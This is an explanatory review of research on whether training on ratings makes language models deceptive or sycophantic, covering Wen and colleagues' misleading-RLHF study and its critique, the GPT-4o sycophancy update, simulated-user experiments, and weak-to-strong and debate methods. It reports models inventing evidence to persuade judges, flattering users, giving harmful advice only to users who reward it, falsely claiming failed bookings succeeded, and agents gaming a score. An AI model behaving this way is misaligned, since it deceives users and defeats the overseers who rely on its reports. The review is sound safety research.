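Rated models have become more convincing than correct in some experiments, though the best-known result is less general than it first appeared. The research on over-optimisation used a large reward model in place of people, so it could not show whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. Testing this requires human judges, questions with known answers, and the same model before and after training.

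### Judges with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had settled which answer was correct, and the other option was the wrong answer that had tempted the most people. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's official tests. There were 34 tests per problem on average.

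For the reading task, the researchers trained with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and compare two models' replies.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters' habits. In a pilot study, raters wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This crude rule correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. Whether a program was actually correct correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

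Real people then judged answers the model gave before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct verdicts.

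| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but the judges approved more of their answers, especially the wrong ones. Wen and colleagues report in their abstract that the rate of false approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming. In relative terms, judges approved wrong answers about 60% more often after training.

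An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. Rad and colleagues measure a fallible grader by J, which equals one minus twice the error rate if half of the answers are right, as is roughly the case for the reading task. For the first row of the table, J would fall from about 0.14 before training to −0.17 afterwards, meaning that the judges went from weakly favouring right answers to favouring wrong ones. By Rad and colleagues' equation, further training on these judges' verdicts would make the model worse.

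Carelessness probably doesn't explain why the judges made more mistakes on the trained models' work. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The result also didn't come from a few gullible people, since over 70% of the reading judges and 90% of the programming judges made more mistakes on the trained models' work.

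### How the wrong answers improved

Before training, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot. It might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or quote evidence unrelated to its choice. After training, it stuck to one answer and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic figures, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing.

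The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, with fewer separate functions. Judges found the code hard to follow and relied on their own tests, which it was good at passing. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem looked worse because it failed the judge's first test, but it passed 58.3% of the official tests.

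The obvious errors disappeared first, as in the made-up example of memos over ten rounds of training. Credit memos are vulnerable in the same way. If raters usually check whether the figures add up and the quotations look plausible, training will improve the arithmetic and the quotations whether or not the forecast improves.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actually being correct, to see whether the flawed reward was responsible. Those models became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less. On the reading task, judges were often unsure about the answers because the training hadn't rewarded good explanations. On the programming task, the judges' confidence became better calibrated.

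The misleading programs were hard to detect automatically. A probe could almost perfectly identify faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on these misleading ones. Developers who test a lie detector on models they have trained to lie may therefore overestimate how well it works.

### Text that the training left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), they report running Wen and colleagues' code for the reading task. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original, but the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues' starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

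The code turned out to cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or word fragments), from an average of about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, not the passage.

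On most questions, then, the model could only guess, and the reward model could not detect invented quotations. Training could still make the arguments sound more convincing, but it probably improved little else.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena type of reward, but made several changes. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 cannot take in such long texts. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to 50%.

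Chandna and colleagues then went back to the shortened passages, again withheld the passage from the reward model, and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have prevented the decline, and they did not have the computing budget to test which.

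Chandna and colleagues attribute the original decline entirely to the missing text. That conclusion is too strong, because the decline did not return when they removed the text again. They also looked only for a rising reward combined with falling accuracy. The original question was whether models become more convincing when they are wrong, which can happen even if accuracy stays flat. Only human judges could settle that, and the study did not use any.

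The programming result has held up better, though Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that task. Training cut off the end of roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. But the reward came from a rule that imitated raters' habits, so the result is only indirect evidence about training on ratings.

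### What raters and models can see

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that real raters with little time cannot check a long article either, and that many developers shorten texts to save computing power. They also said they had not told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions these choices. That is mostly fair, although an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them.

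The reply is persuasive about raters in general but less so about this experiment. The human judges had the passage for three minutes, long enough to look up a quotation. The reward model could not look up anything, so the training used a rater less informed than the people it was meant to represent. But a rater who receives a two-page credit memo without the loan agreements is in much the same position as that reward model, and for such a rater the original experiment may be a better guide than the corrected one.

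The two papers suggest that much depends on who has the evidence. In the original experiment, neither the model nor the reward model had enough of it, and the arguments became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. In the corrected version, both had all of it, and accuracy rose by 23 points even though the reward model was imperfect. Neither paper tested the case that matters most for an analyst, in which the model has read all the documents and the rater has read only the memo. Lang and colleagues' theory suggests that such a rater will reward whatever looks best from the memo alone. But the model would at least be able to get the answer right, which the model in the original experiment usually couldn't.

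Developers can check for this problem before training by giving a well-informed person exactly what the rater will receive and asking whether it is enough to tell a good memo from a bad one. Chandna and colleagues ran a version of this check with GPT-4o, and it would have taken little effort to run it before the original experiment.

Both papers used small models (seven or eight billion parameters) and questions with a single right answer. Wen and colleagues' judges only had to decide whether an answer was correct. Deciding whether an estimate of 95% should have been 70% is harder, and nobody in either experiment had to do it.

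### The GPT-4o update

Developers can give paid annotators more documents and more time, but they have much less control over users. The best-documented failure of user feedback is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Within three days of starting the release, OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

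In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, it listed changes that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

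A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal puts memo B one point ahead of memo A, while thumbs data puts A ahead by 1.5 points. If thumbs data has a weight of w in the combined reward and the main signal has the rest, A's lead is

1.5w − (1 − w) = 2.5w − 1

which is positive once w passes 40%. If w starts at 20%, a change that adds 15 points leaves B ahead, and so does a second change of the same size when the developer tests it alone. With both changes, w is 50% and A wins. Under strong optimisation pressure, the model would then swing from mostly B to mostly A.

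OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but the company did not use any test of sycophancy in deciding whether to launch. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the trial over the testers and released the update.

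The trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. User approval was therefore part of both the reward and the evidence that training had worked, so a model that had learned to please its users would do well on both. The testers' vague unease was better evidence because they weren't asking for advice about their own lives.

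OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change, so it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed. It also pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so dropping user feedback would discard useful information. OpenAI described the model's manner more than its accuracy and didn't say whether factual answers became worse. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the numbers look good.

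### Why agreement earns good ratings

The GPT-4o episode suggests that users reward agreement, but it can't show how strongly, because so much changed at once. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this more directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They ran three experiments with 2,405 people, using advice about personal conflicts, such as quarrels over household chores or with relatives.

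In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat the person's actions as either reasonable or unreasonable. People rated the agreeable version's replies 9% higher for quality, about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

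The agreeable version did not serve people well by most standards. Those who had talked to it were 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in situations in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants trusted the advice less when they were told an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

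In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, some participants described the agreeable chatbot as fair or objective. Such comments were about equally common for both versions, appearing in 7% of written impressions of the agreeable one and 8% of those of the other. A client who gives memo A a thumbs-up may sincerely believe the analyst was impartial. If so, asking users to reward honesty would be unlikely to help.

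The comparison was harsh, though. The disagreeing chatbot had instructions to treat people's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and none of the experiments included a neutral version. Half a point is a fairly small advantage for agreement when the alternative is condemnation. Memo B might lose much less, because it only partly disagrees with the client and concerns a firm's debts rather than the client's character. The participants all lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may prefer a different tone.

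### How sycophantic the models were

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They counted only replies that clearly took a side. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

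The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. That means the models endorsed users about 58% of the time if the increase is relative, or about 87% if it is in points. The text reads like a relative increase, but the chart's caption describes each bar as the difference from the 39% human baseline, which implies points. The Reddit result can only be in points, because the human baseline there was zero by design. Points therefore seem more likely.

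These figures don't show that ratings caused the sycophancy, since the researchers tested finished models without comparing them with versions from before preference training. Reddit readers may also be harsher than most people, although a check against crowdworkers' judgements gave similar results.

The figures are also somewhat old. According to Cheng and colleagues' preprint, the tests ran from March to August 2025, and the models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Developers have since replaced these models, and the GPT-4o episode gave them good reason to work on the problem. The results are a baseline for testing the models of late 2026, but a poor guide to how those models behave.

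### Training on thumbs

Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had studied the effect of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In each round, the model in training talked to these simulated users and was then trained on their ratings. The starting model, a version of Llama 3 with safety training, behaved well in nearly all of the test situations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

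The conversations covered four kinds of request:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful habits, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In political discussions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying cigarettes for the first time, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. (The simulated users enjoyed the experience and then gave better ratings.)
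- When a booking failed, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

The booking case is closest to an analyst's work. As in the example of the failed search for lawsuits, the user could not see the error, so hiding it earned the better rating.

The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy chats in which only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This kind of behaviour is hard to see in averages. Suppose a model gives 98% of clients the correct 70% chance of default but tells the 2% who like certainty that the chance is 95%. Its average forecast is 70.5%, so a calibration test that pooled all the clients would almost certainly miss the problem.

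Standard tests also failed to detect the behaviour. Training on user feedback often left the models' scores on public sycophancy tests unchanged, even when every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the scores were the same as before training. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need to inspect conversations like those in training, since a general test may not include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

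The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect on the therapy chats, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved scores on the sycophancy tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

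Williams and colleagues also let one trained model reason privately before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified its harmful advice as being good for the user. So a developer who reads a model's reasoning about memo A might find a sincere-sounding case for 95% and no mention of pleasing the client.

All of this evidence comes from simulated users, in situations that the researchers picked because they expected trouble. They describe the setup with first-time harmful actions as unrealistic. The experiments show what training can do with bad feedback, but not how common such feedback is. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a mild preference for agreement is widespread. Users probably also commonly reward a false claim that a booking went through, at least until they find out it is false.

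Annotators have one advantage over users here. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, whereas users reveal their beliefs in their questions and earlier conversations. A developer training an analyst could reduce this problem by removing the client's view from the prompt when the question doesn't depend on it.

### Competing for an audience

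Some reports have to persuade readers who never asked the question. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models got better at persuading these audiences but became less honest. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

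The last figure means that disinformation nearly tripled, although the number of false posts also depends on the starting number. The models became less honest even when explicitly told to stay truthful. Asking for accurate analysis in the prompt may therefore do little to counteract a reward that favours something else.

The audiences were simulated, so the percentages are weak evidence about real markets, but the incentive is realistic. A research firm could train its model on which memos lead clients to renew their subscriptions, and clients would usually renew before the debts fell due. Clients who kept a record of the firm's forecasts could eventually reward accuracy, but the firm would earn money immediately from memos that sound certain.

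## Can a model become more accurate than its raters?

A model can become more accurate than its raters if training on their flawed labels brings out knowledge it already gained in pretraining. Models have done this in several experiments, but they improved little on the task most like learning from ratings, and almost not at all when the mistakes in the labels were easy to predict.

### Measuring the gap

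Testing this on people is awkward, because if a model really surpassed its raters, they would struggle to grade it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the human's place. Their test has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
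3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small model picks the sounder of two credit memos 70% of the time, and the large model does so 90% of the time after training on correct choices. If the large model reaches 78% after training on the small model's choices, it has recovered 8 of the 20 percentage points between them, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the large model is no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would after training on correct choices.

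A model with a high PGR can still be inaccurate, since the ceiling may be low. The measure is also erratic when the gap is small. With a ceiling of 72% in this example, a chance gain of one percentage point would raise the PGR by 0.5.

### What GPT-4 learned from a weaker model

Burns and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on labels from weaker supervisor models, some as weak as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but they recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors.

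The third task was reward modelling, using OpenAI's own data for ChatGPT. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This result is the most relevant to training on ratings, and Burns and colleagues could not explain why students did so much worse on this task than on the others. The "correct" answers were human preferences, so even a student with a PGR of one would have been a good predictor of approval, and it might still favour memo A.

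Simple changes to the training helped. One was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modelling, training the student first on the text of the replies, ignoring which one was preferred, added 10 to 20 percentage points to the PGR. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought the PGR to between 30 and 40%, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

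Students often improve at first and then begin to learn the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap in size between student and supervisor was large, accuracy on the reward modelling task began to fall before the student had gone through the data once.

### Mistakes that a student can predict

Burns and colleagues also compared sets of labels with the same number of errors in different patterns. The student became far more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but barely improved on the supervisor when it could reproduce the supervisor's errors perfectly. In the most extreme version, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every question. The average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the reward for confidence it dropped from around 0.8 to 0.05.

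In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Language models learn from human writing, so people's mistakes may be much easier for them to predict than a small model's. For example, it isn't difficult to learn that raters like firm wording. The tasks may also have been unusually easy, because the pretraining text probably contained similar questions with good answers.

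Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out what a student inherits when its answers depend on the labels in a simple, linear way. In the basic case, the supervisor's squared error has a part that the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part that it filters out:

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + floor

The floor is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student is more accurate than its supervisor exactly when the floor is smaller than the part of the supervisor's error that the student doesn't inherit. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the floor is 2, a student that inherits 1 has an error of 3, but a student that inherits 4 has an error of 6. A developer therefore can't choose raters on accuracy alone, because a less accurate group might train a better analyst if the model can't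 represent that group's mistakes.

Li and Cai also prove that comparing supervisors with one another doesn't reveal the error they all share. Without correct labels, two situations can look identical but call for opposite decisions about whom to trust. A fairly small number of correct labels can be enough to distinguish them, so even a few old credit cases with known outcomes would be valuable. The exact formulas don't carry over to training a whole language model, which isn't linear.

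Unfamiliar cases are another problem. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes tests in which the data changed between the supervisor's training and the student's. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor. A model that learned from raters used to ordinary years might have similar problems in a banking crisis.

### A much higher score in 2026

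Researchers at Anthropic have since closed nearly the whole gap on one dataset. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on comparisons of chat replies and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Both models were small. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data. The model gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's own preferences well enough.

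The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see a score based on the correct answers, which a developer with only flawed ratings could not do. Some agents picked out lucky runs, or changed one prediction at a time to see which label raised the score. The 0.97 result shows that a good method exists for this dataset, but the agents relied on the correct answers to find it. A developer could run the same kind of search on old credit cases and hope that the winning method works on new ones. The mixed results on other data suggest that it sometimes would.

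### Using ratings to correct the training data

All these students only had to choose between answers, but an analyst has to write them. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested models that wrote database queries, replies to instructions and solutions to school mathematics problems. A small model supplied both the demonstrations for a larger model to imitate and the comparisons for preference training.

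Through imitation, the larger models became more accurate than the demonstrations on every task, though they remained much less accurate than when they learned from correct demonstrations. Ye and colleagues then trained them on the small model's comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. This added little or nothing, and sometimes made the models worse. DPO did help when the comparisons always favoured the better answer.

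Ye and colleagues think the penalty for drift explains much of this. When comparisons were unreliable, only a strong penalty prevented over-optimisation. But a strong penalty also stops the model from changing enough to lose any mistakes it learned from its demonstrations.

They therefore used the comparisons to repair the demonstrations. They split the demonstrations in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model write new answers for the half it had not seen. The supervisor then compared the old and new answers. New answers it preferred could replace the old ones, up to 15% of the data per round. Finally, they trained a fresh model on the revised data. This method did better than DPO in all four of their settings. Swapping in new answers without the supervisor's comparisons made the model worse, so even unreliable comparisons were useful.

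Whether the repair helps still depends on what the rater prefers. Suppose a rater compares 200 pairs of old and new memos. Exactly one memo in each pair is sound, the old one in 100 pairs and the new one in the other 100. A rater who picks the sound memo 60% of the time accepts 60 improvements and 40 bad replacements, so the data gain 20 sound memos. If the rater is drawn to confident memos and picks the sound one only 40% of the time, the data lose 20 sound memos.

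Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with people, who had a minute or two to write each answer and up to a minute to compare two answers. One worker, asked to explain the machine-learning method "random forest", described a forest missing from maps. A worker later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Repairing the data again beat DPO, which levelled off. But the comparisons seem to have been fairly easy even in a hurry, and being short of time is different from lacking knowledge. Ye and colleagues also left open whether training against a separate reward model would work better than DPO.

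### Answers that fit together

Developers could also leave the raters out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models on labels the models had produced themselves. Their algorithm looks for a set of labels with a high score on

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how easily the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight in the score. For example, the model might have to label the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests", along with the reverse of each. Labeling both claims true and their reverses false scores well because one idea of harmlessness explains all four labels. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and mostly keeps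 changes that raise the score.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human ratings) |
| Guessing which of two authors is male | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

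The model's own labels nearly matched the correct ones, and they beat human ratings on the only task in the table that used such ratings. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 this way. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another reward model, so they don't show that the assistant was more accurate.

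*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation based on coherence, which is how probable a model's answers are when taken together. A pretrained model is a good guide to which answers belong together, and following it limits overfitting. The method still relies on people because the model learned from what they wrote.

The method developed by Wen, Ankner and colleagues can't find a standard that the text doesn't suggest. They invented a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and the method did no better than chance at predicting this judge's choices. A client with unusual requirements would therefore have to state them.

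Consistent answers can still be wrong. Estimates of 95% for default and 5% for survival are consistent with each other, but so are estimates of 70% and 30%. A model that overstated every risk in the same way could pass any check for contradictions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved a similar point about contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that trains a probe on a model's internal activity to give opposite answers for a statement and its negation. Truth has this property, but so do arbitrary features unrelated to truth. In an example from a talk on this research, the text included the opinions of Alice, an anti-capitalist who is always wrong about companies and right about everything else. About half the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

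Mutual predictability makes this less likely, but a popular theory among credit analysts could be as internally consistent as the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on data where some other feature stood out more than truth, where one answer was much more common, or where the question had no right answer. None was reliable on all three, and combining methods helped only partly. The methods were often overconfident on questions about values. Without correct labels, a developer might never notice such failures.

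Calibration is especially hard to check this way. In a discussion of the self-labelling paper on the forum LessWrong, one participant doubted that anyone could be confident of a model's calibration without labelled cases like those it would be used on, and suggested asking the model whether a probability lies within a certain range. A client could ask whether the chance of default is between 65 and 75%, which is the point on which memos A and B differ. But the client could not check the answer by seeing whether the firm defaulted.

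### Working out what the rater believed

A mistaken rating can still be informative if the developer knows what the rater missed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting each rating to what the rater believed the model had done. They treat the value of a piece of work as a sum over its features:

true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its worth to the rater)

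rating = sum of (strength the rater believes is there × its worth to the rater)

Suppose memo A gives a clear answer but overstates its confidence. The rater misses the overstatement and gives the memo 2 points. Ordinary training would credit those points to the whole memo, but a developer who knows what the rater noticed would credit them only to the clear answer. The rater then reads a similar memo with access to the loan agreements, notices the overstatement and gives the memo −1. Overstating confidence must therefore lower the score by 3 points, so memo A's true value is 2 − 3 = −1.

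If raters never spotted an overstatement, their ratings would be consistent with any view of overstatement, including approval. Lang and Forré give the example of a security flaw in a program. If the rater misses the flaw every time, the ratings are compatible with a goal that rewards such flaws, but one program in which the rater notices the flaw is enough to remove the ambiguity. So raters can often miss a fault, as long as they sometimes catch it and the developer knows when they did.

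The proposal also takes the rater's values as given. If a rater sees that 95% is too high but likes the memo anyway, there is no false belief to correct, and training would teach the model the same preference.

Nobody has a full list of what raters notice, so Lang and Forré suggest an approximation. A capable model's internal activity would represent the features that are present. Its activity when told to think like a typical human evaluator would represent the features the rater sees, though an earlier, less capable version of the model might also serve. The developer would fit the ratings to this humanlike activity, then apply the resulting feature values to the capable model's ordinary activity. This deliberately builds the kind of human simulator that Christiano and colleagues feared training would produce by accident. Lang and Forré call simulating the human the most speculative part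 of their proposal, and they ran no experiments. In earlier simulations by Lang and colleagues, training succeeded only when the procedure had the rater's exact beliefs, and it sometimes failed even then.

### A more decisive test

A better test would use questions that raters predictably get wrong and on which the model can do better. Researchers would train one copy of the model on the correct answers to show that it can get these questions right. They would then train another copy on the raters' judgements and check whether it repeats their mistakes or gives the correct answers.

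Overall accuracy can hide how many of the raters' mistakes a model has copied. Suppose raters are right on 800 questions and predictably wrong on 200. One model correctly answers 760 of the first group and 100 of the second. Another correctly answers all 800 of the first group but only 60 of the second. Both score 86%, but the second model has copied 140 of the raters' mistakes, compared with 100 for the first.

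Burns and colleagues trained a student model on a supervisor's verdicts and included each verdict in the question. The student copied the verdict almost every time, even though it was able to do better. The experiment differs from training on human ratings because the supervisor was a small model, and human raters don't write their mistakes into the question.

On the task of guessing an author's gender, five human annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test pairs. The model could reach 80%, but it fell short of that when given 48 examples with human labels, so the labels didn't bring out its full ability. However, only 54% of those labels were correct, barely better than chance, and it isn't clear that the mistakes followed a pattern.

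People make predictable mistakes on the questions about common misconceptions. The model did well on these questions, but the researchers didn't train it on the judgements of people who held the misconceptions. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, who sometimes chose a persuasive falsehood, could supply such judgements.

The test for an analyst could use several hundred old credit files. One copy of the model would learn from the outcomes and another from raters who had seen only the memos. If the first copy put firms like the one in the example at 70% and the second put them at 95%, the ratings would have caused the second copy's error. None of these researchers ran such a test.

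A model might have the right answer internally even when it writes something else. Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this. They used correct labels to train a simple probe that reads answers from the original model's internal activity, and it was 72% accurate on average across a set of language tasks. After the model had trained on the weak supervisor's labels, a probe of the same kind reached 78%, clearly better than the model's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, though the researchers still needed correct labels to train the probe.

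Probes that don't use correct labels have a mixed record. Contrast-consistent search was only 63% accurate on the common misconceptions, while the self-labelling method was 91% accurate. One method that Anthropic's agents found combined such a probe with the weak labels and a consistency check. It reached a PGR of 0.93, though with the same help from the correct answers as the agents' other results. Probes did little better than chance on the misleading programs described earlier, the kind of case where a developer would most want them.

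These results are uneven, and a probe may have learned to predict an opinion like Alice's instead of the truth, so probes look too unreliable to be the main safeguard. They could still help reviewers choose which credit memos to check. If a probe of the model's internal activity gave 70% and the memo gave 95%, someone should check the memo against the loan agreements.

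## The view that raters need help

On the third view, developers should keep human judgement but stop asking raters to judge whole reports alone. A rater who can't tell whether a borrower's chance of default is 70% or 95% may still be able to tell whether a quotation is genuine, whether a criticism is fair, or who is right about one disputed step. Another model can find the quotation, the criticism or the step. For example, checking a credit memo against the loan agreements is much easier when someone has already found the right clause.

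### Help with the two memos

The simplest way to help raters is to split a memo into claims small enough to check. Memo B's 70% chance of default might rest on three estimates: a 25% chance that the firm gets a new loan, a 10% chance of default if it does, and a 90% chance if it doesn't.

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 90% = 70%

Memo A's estimate of a 95% chance of default depends on a much bolder claim. If a new loan would cut that chance to 10%, the estimate can be right only if the firm has at most a 6% chance of getting one, even if default is certain without it. A rater who learns that two banks have already offered terms can reject that claim without estimating anything else.

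Some of the smaller questions will still be hard, such as how much a bank's offer is worth. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about AI safety research, where experts may disagree about how much an experiment proves. Splitting a question is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

Software can also check a memo's quotations by searching for the exact words in the loan agreements. This catches invented clauses, but it misses cases where the memo quotes a real clause and omits the following sentence that lets the firm postpone its repayments.

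A critique leaves the rater with less work. A second model reads memo A and the agreements, then writes that the memo ignores the postponement clause. The rater only has to look up the clause and decide whether it matters.

In a debate, one model defends 95%, another defends 70%, and each attacks the other's weakest claims. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training models this way. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a model would do best by telling the truth.

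An expert can also write a rubric, a scoring guide that gives points for specific things. A rubric for credit memos might give two points for naming an event that could prevent default, and three for a probability that follows from the memo's own estimates. A less expert rater, or a model, can then apply the rubric to thousands of memos.

### Debate against a single adviser

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) was an early success with human judges. The judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers, and could show the judge short quotations that software had confirmed were exact. Most debaters had experience in competitive debate. For comparison, judges also worked with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

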